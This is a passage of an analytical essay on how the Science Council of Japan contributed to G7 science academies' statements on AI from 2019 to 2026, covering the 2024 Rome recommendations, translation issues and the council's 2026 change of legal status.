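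Bleasdale used only published texts, interviewed nobody, and warned that a match between themes does not mean that one side influenced the other. Elsewhere he is less cautious, and writes that the data "points towards S-Statements being effective". The study does not support that claim. Summit communiqués cover so many subjects that some overlap is inevitable, and governments can address a theme without accepting any of the academies' advice on it.

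The study's origin is another reason for caution. A network of academies funded it, and the network's leaders hoped the report would encourage academies to engage more with their governments. The favourable conclusions are therefore weaker evidence than they would be from an outside body. The findings may still be correct, and the result on AI is not flattering to the academies.

For themes where governments are ahead, Bleasdale advises academies to follow the leaders' texts more closely and to write about new subjects "even while the scientific consensus is still forming", as long as they admit this. On that advice, a short and tentative statement on generative AI would have been worth attempting in early 2023. But the academies' main advantage over other advisers is that governments expect them to be right, and a hurried text could easily have dated within months. OpenAI released GPT-4,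 a much more capable model, one week after the Tokyo symposium.

Margaret Hamburg and Stephanie Burton, who lead the partnership, answer in their preface that published texts miss much of what academies do. They write that a subject absent from a communiqué may still have come up in "behind-the-scenes discussions" or in later talks. That is surely true of some subjects, but it makes the academies' influence very hard to disprove, since only matches between their statements and the communiqués then count as evidence. Interviews with the officials who draft communiqués would be a better test. In Tokyo the academies had direct access to Kishida and Goto, but the Science Council of Japan's report on that day does not include their replies.

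## The second AI statement and what followed, 2024 to 2026

The academies issued their second AI statement in Rome in April 2024. They began it by citing the Hiroshima guiding principles and code of conduct, which the G7 had issued six months earlier.

Six members of the SCJ's subcommittee had reviewed the second draft on 8 February. The SCJ's minutes do not record who handled which theme, but Kurohashi Sadao very probably handled AI. He was one of the group's two secretaries and a language-technology researcher who then headed Japan's National Institute of Informatics. According to the transcript of the SCJ's October 2025 general assembly, he gave the members a lecture on generative AI.

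Italy's Accademia Nazionale dei Lincei hosted the meeting on 11 and 12 April. Mitsuishi, the SCJ's president and a mechanical engineer, chaired the AI session, according to the Science Council of Japan's *Gサイエンス学術会議2024概要* (2024). The academies discussed all six themes in panels and handed the statements to the Italian government. Chairing the session gave Japan a visible role, but the text must have been almost finished by then, so Mitsuishi's role as chair is poor evidence that he shaped the wording.

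Eight presidents signed the statement. Its cover lists both the S7 and the SSH7, but the British Academy was the only signatory from outside the S7's regular membership.

### The twelve points

The G7 Science Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2024) makes twelve recommendations in about three pages:

1. Protection of powerful systems against cyber and physical attack, and clear information for users about what happens to their data.
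2. Safety guarantees before deployment, followed by monitoring, with documentation that the law requires.
3. Legally enforced standards for AI-generated content, and lifelong education in recognising it.
4. An overhaul of copyright and other intellectual property law.
5. Wider access to computing power, and more energy-efficient data centres.
6. Democratic oversight of decisions about open-source models.
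7. Quick action on autonomous weapons.
8. Alignment of AI with human values and ethics.
9. A fair distribution of AI's benefits, with attention to jobs.
10. Cooperation between the public and private sectors, within limits that society sets.
11. Research that combines technical fields with the humanities and social sciences.
12. Public education and dialogue about what AI can and cannot do.

The 2019 statement was longer and gave reasons for much of its advice, while the 2024 statement mostly makes recommendations without explaining them. It does not rank its twelve points, so it offers little help to a minister who has money or parliamentary time for only two. The US National Academies' *Joint Science Academies Statements on Global Issues* describes such texts as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". That description is hard to reconcile with the 2024 statement's call for new laws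 on documentation, content and copyright.

### Changes since 2019

The largest change concerns proof of safety. In 2019 the academies thought that systems might have to be provably correct where human vulnerability was involved, and their main example of a physical danger was robots working beside people. In 2024 they worried about whether people could keep control of AI, and wrote that as systems become more capable and harder to control, "formal safety guarantees will be required before deployment can proceed". They also wanted strict standards for testing and for monitoring after release, ideally by independent bodies that also check for hidden bias.

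A mathematical proof of safety needs an exact definition of safe behaviour, and in 2024 nobody had one for a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Taken literally, the recommendation would have kept the most capable models off the market. The academies do not say whether they intended this, how capable a system must be for the recommendation to apply, or who would accept the guarantee.

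The academies slightly weakened their position on the right to challenge a decision. In 2019 they wanted people to be able to contest an important decision. In 2024 they observed that explainability, avenues for redress and "algorithmic recourse" help individuals to challenge AI decisions, but they listed these as useful features of a system rather than as entitlements. Algorithmic recourse usually means telling people what they could change to get a different result, such as paying off a debt before reapplying for a loan. The 2024 statement also omits the earlier discussion of how much performance one might give up for a better explanation, but it adds a call for the law to require documentation of what a system can do and where its use is appropriate.

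The passage on autonomous weapons is more urgent but less specific than the one in the 2019 statement. The academies repeat their earlier warnings about dangers including an arms race and misuse by terrorists. They report that some people want a ban and others want strict regulation with human oversight, and again they do not choose between the two. In 2019 they had named the relevant UN body as the place for this work and had wanted specific people to remain legally accountable for each weapon. Now they call for "quick action by society" without saying who should act.

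The academies became more concrete about jobs. In 2019 they had mainly recommended research and education, but they now suggest that governments should consider incentives for AI that meets unmet needs "rather than simply replacing humans in existing roles". This returns to the view in the 2018 Ottawa text that the effect on work depends on the direction of innovation, but leaves out that text's proposals on pay, hours and taxes. The advice would be difficult to apply. The same translation program can serve people who could never afford a translator and take work from translators, and the academies do not explain how an official would distinguish the two uses.

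Alignment, the problem of making AI systems follow human values and intentions, was one of several new subjects and has its own point in the statement. The academies want governments to take cultural diversity into account and to deal with near-term harm to vulnerable groups. They add that the economic and social costs of alignment should be transparent and considered in decisions about when to use AI. This is a useful admission that a safer system may cost more or do less, although they give no estimate.

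The academies were cautious about open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Such models help public-sector researchers and small companies, but the public bears the risk of misuse. The academies therefore want democratic oversight of decisions to allow or restrict powerful models, and they want every copy of an open model to follow the same safety rules as a company's private model. The principle is fair but hard to enforce. A regulator can inspect a model before its release but can do little about thousands of modified copies afterwards, so safety would depend mostly on the initial decision to allow or restrict the model.

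The academies recommend addressing copyright through legislation, self-regulation by industry and independent oversight, but they do not settle whether developers need permission to train on protected works. Japanese law has allowed such training in many circumstances since 2019, and an overhaul could make it stricter. On computing power, the academies call the cost of large systems a barrier to entry and propose intergovernmental research hubs. They do not repeat their 2018 and 2023 warnings about monopolies and oligopolies.

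The point on cooperation with business contains the statement's most far-reaching idea after the safety guarantees. It says that society should draw "red lines" through regulators and democratic processes, and that developers should bear the burden of showing that their systems do not cross them. The academies do not propose any specific red lines, which would have been the hardest part to agree on and the most useful to a government.

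### "Formal" guarantees in Japanese

The Science Council of Japan's provisional translation renders the "formal safety guarantees" as *kōteki hoshō*, public or official guarantees. In English, "formal" can mean official, as in a formal approval, or mathematical, as in a formal proof, but Japanese uses separate words for these. A Japanese minister would expect an authority to certify a system before release, while a computer scientist reading the English would more likely expect a proof that the system meets its specification. An authority can certify a system based on ordinary tests, and a company can prove something about its software without involving an authority.

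The mathematical sense fits the English better, because the next sentence uses software engineering terms such as "requirements verification", and in 2019 the academies had recommended formal verification for robots. The SCJ does not explain its choice, but the translator may have chosen the official sense because of the reference to independent bodies. The usual technical word, *keishikiteki*, would also have caused trouble, because in everyday Japanese it often means "for form's sake" and could suggest an empty guarantee. A short note in brackets would have solved the problem, like those the translator added elsewhere to explain "stewardship" and "costs of alignment".

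The translation also narrows the role of the independent bodies. In the English, they would ideally carry out testing and monitoring as well as check for bias, but the Japanese links them only to the check for bias. Japanese readers would therefore have seen a larger role for official approval, and a smaller one for outside testers, than the English describes.

### The SCJ's own advice on generative AI

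On 27 February 2025 the SCJ published its own recommendation, whose title translates as "Towards a society that accepts and makes use of generative AI". The summary (Science Council of Japan, 2025) lists risks including false output, fraud, manipulation of public opinion, leaks of confidential information and copyright infringement. It also presents AI as a powerful remedy for labour shortages and long working hours. The SCJ recommends that Japan work on the risks while actively developing and using the technology, and that it lead the world in designing a society where people and AI coexist.

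The recommendation and the Rome statement both call for protection against cyber and physical attacks, AI that fits human values and ethics, and priority for the most important problems of the planet, society and the economy. In Japanese, the sentences on attacks and on priorities are so similar that coincidence is unlikely. The SCJ may have borrowed from the Rome text, which is ten months older. The same Japanese specialists may also have worked on both, in which case either text could have influenced the other.

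The SCJ wants a national strategy to make Japan more competitive. It also wants more support for open research and development, whereas the academies in Rome emphasized the dangers of open models. The SCJ argues that conventional regulation cannot keep up with AI and prefers "agile" governance, in which government, companies and other groups keep revising the rules together. It recommends procedures for investigating accidents and quick relief for victims, neither of which is in the joint statement, and arrangements for bringing Japanese thinking into international rule-making on AI. The summary does not require an official or mathematical guarantee before deployment, and it does not mention weapons.

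These differences are reasonable for a body advising one country that is trying to catch up in AI. They also suggest that the strictest parts of the Rome statement were not Japanese priorities, though the SCJ may have accepted them in an international statement without thinking them suitable for a domestic text.

The SCJ kept promoting its recommendation. In June 2026 it announced a publicity leaflet, and it said it planned to hold an AI event for school and university students that August at Tokyo's Miraikan science museum.

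### Ottawa, 2025

The next S7 statement on AI, "Advanced Technologies and Data Security", was as much about data. The Royal Society of Canada led the work on the four-page text, which was published on 8 May 2025. Leopoldina's *Advanced Technologies and Data Security* (2025) lists it under generative AI, large language models, privacy, innovation policy and big data. These subjects continue the Rome statement's points on personal data and generative AI, but have less to do with its concerns about weapons and jobs.

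Five members of the SCJ's subcommittee had reviewed the drafts on 12 February. The minutes again give only surnames, but if the Sako listed was Sako Kazue, a cryptographer at Waseda University, she was the natural choice to handle this text. Hibiya, the subcommittee's chair and by then also vice-president for international affairs, represented the SCJ in Ottawa from 6 to 8 May.

Hibiya and Mitsuishi took the statements to Prime Minister Ishiba Shigeru on 12 June. According to the Science Council of Japan's account of that day's press conference, Ishiba told them after the press had left that he wanted to use the proposals in the summit's discussions. This was more than Takaichi offered a year later, but Ishiba did not single out any recommendation, on AI or anything else.

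They also delivered a shorter document, *The Ottawa Declaration of the Science Academies of the G7* (2025), dated 2 June. In it, the seven academies ask their countries to keep supporting academic freedom and the autonomy of institutions, and commit themselves to defending the integrity of science and of "science advice systems". The declaration does not name any government. idw's *G7 science academies publish Ottawa Declaration in support of academic freedom* (2025), a release on a German science news service, links it to restrictions around the world, particularly events in the United States. The subject also concerned the SCJ directly, because nine days after the declaration, and one day before the visit to Ishiba, Japan's parliament passed a law that changed the SCJ's legal form.

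### Paris, 2026

In 2026 the academies wrote about satellites, the Arctic and brain health, and did not return to AI as a theme. The National Academy of Sciences' summary of the brain statement does mention AI as one of the advances opening new opportunities for research, whereas in 2016 the academies had hoped that brain research would lead to better AI.

Japan's most visible contribution in Paris was a round table on academic freedom and the independence of academies. According to the SCJ's *Gサイエンス学術会議（Ｓ７）2026 開催結果 概要* (2026), the SCJ led the session, building on talks in its International Advisory Board, and Mitsuishi raised the protection of researchers and the need for international cooperation. The published record links the SCJ to this session far more clearly than to any sentence in the AI statements.

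Another group of academies did choose AI that year. India held the presidency of BRICS, the group of large emerging economies that began with Brazil, Russia, India and China, and India's science academy convened a forum on AI for sustainable development. Asianet Newsable's *BRICS Science Academies Forum 2026 on AI for sustainable development* (2026) reports that academies from ten countries reviewed a draft declaration. In their joint statement, the BRICS Science Academies Forum (2026) complain that AI capability "remains concentrated in a few countries and firms". The G7 academies had made a milder version of this point in Rome, when they called for wider access to computing power. The BRICS academies, whose countries mostly lack that power, were demanding a share of it.

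### The SCJ's new legal form

Under the law of June 2025, the SCJ became a corporation on 1 October 2026. The debate about its status had begun with the six refused appointments of 2020. An outline by the Science Council of Japan compares the two systems:

| | Until September 2026 | From October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Organ of the Cabinet Office | Corporation set up by the state |
| Members | 210, retiring at 70 | 250, retiring at 75 |
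| Final say on members | The prime minister | The SCJ |
| Money | State budget | Subsidy of the amount the government considers necessary |

The new SCJ must also draw up medium-term and yearly plans and assess its own work. It has auditors and a committee that advises on its management, and a separate government committee evaluates it.

The government argued that the SCJ would be more independent outside the state, and that a publicly funded body should accept outside checks. Its case is strong on membership, because a prime minister can no longer reject a nominee as Suga did. The SCJ nevertheless passed a resolution calling for a fundamental revision of the bill, which it considered a threat to its independence. The Liberal Democratic Party, Komeito and Nippon Ishin passed the law, according to Akahata (2026), the newspaper of the Communist Party, which opposed it.

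After the vote, six former presidents called on Ishiba to protect the SCJ's autonomy under the new system. They included Onishi, Yamagiwa and Kajita, who had led the SCJ during the S7 meetings of 2016, 2019 and 2023. Japan Press (2025), which is also close to the Communist Party, objects that the prime minister appoints the auditors and evaluators, and that people he designated had a say in the committee that chose the first new members.

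That last objection is accurate, but the effect was probably small. Mitsuishi appointed the selection committee after consulting the president of the Japan Academy and a full-time member of the government's science and technology council. According to slides by the Science Council of Japan, the committee considered 855 recommendations from universities, learned societies, businesses and others for 125 places, and the SCJ's assembly had to approve the result. The funding and evaluation arrangements are a better reason for concern because they last. A government that disliked the SCJ's advice could cut its subsidy without rejecting any nominees.

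The danger is smaller for S7 statements than for advice within Japan, because six foreign academies also have to agree on the text. Domestic pressure could still make the SCJ more timid in commenting on drafts, and nobody outside would notice if the minutes contained as little detail as they do now.

The new body held its first assembly on 1 October with 229 members, 104 of them from the old one. They elected Kato Kazuto, an emeritus professor of Osaka University who works in the medical and life sciences. Before the vote, according to Akahata, Kato promised to protect the SCJ's independence. He said problems such as AI need ethical and social judgement informed by history as well as scientific knowledge, and that the SCJ's strength was its coverage of every discipline. The six rejected scholars' terms had run out on 30 September. The Cabinet Committee of parliament's lower house had asked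 the government in May 2025 to explain the refusals, but the Japanese news agency Kyodo (2026) reported that the SCJ's status had changed without an explanation. Kato said an explanation was still needed.

The SCJ's place in the S7 looks secure for now. The law keeps it as the representative of Japan's scientists at home and abroad, and in October 2026 its website still listed the S7 first among its international activities. The future of the subcommittee that reviews the drafts is less certain, because the law does not prescribe the SCJ's committees. The SCJ planned to base its new internal rules on the old ones, according to slides it presented in August. The US National Academy of Sciences hosts the S7 in 2027, so on the usual timetable the first drafts should reach Kato's SCJ in the winter or early spring.
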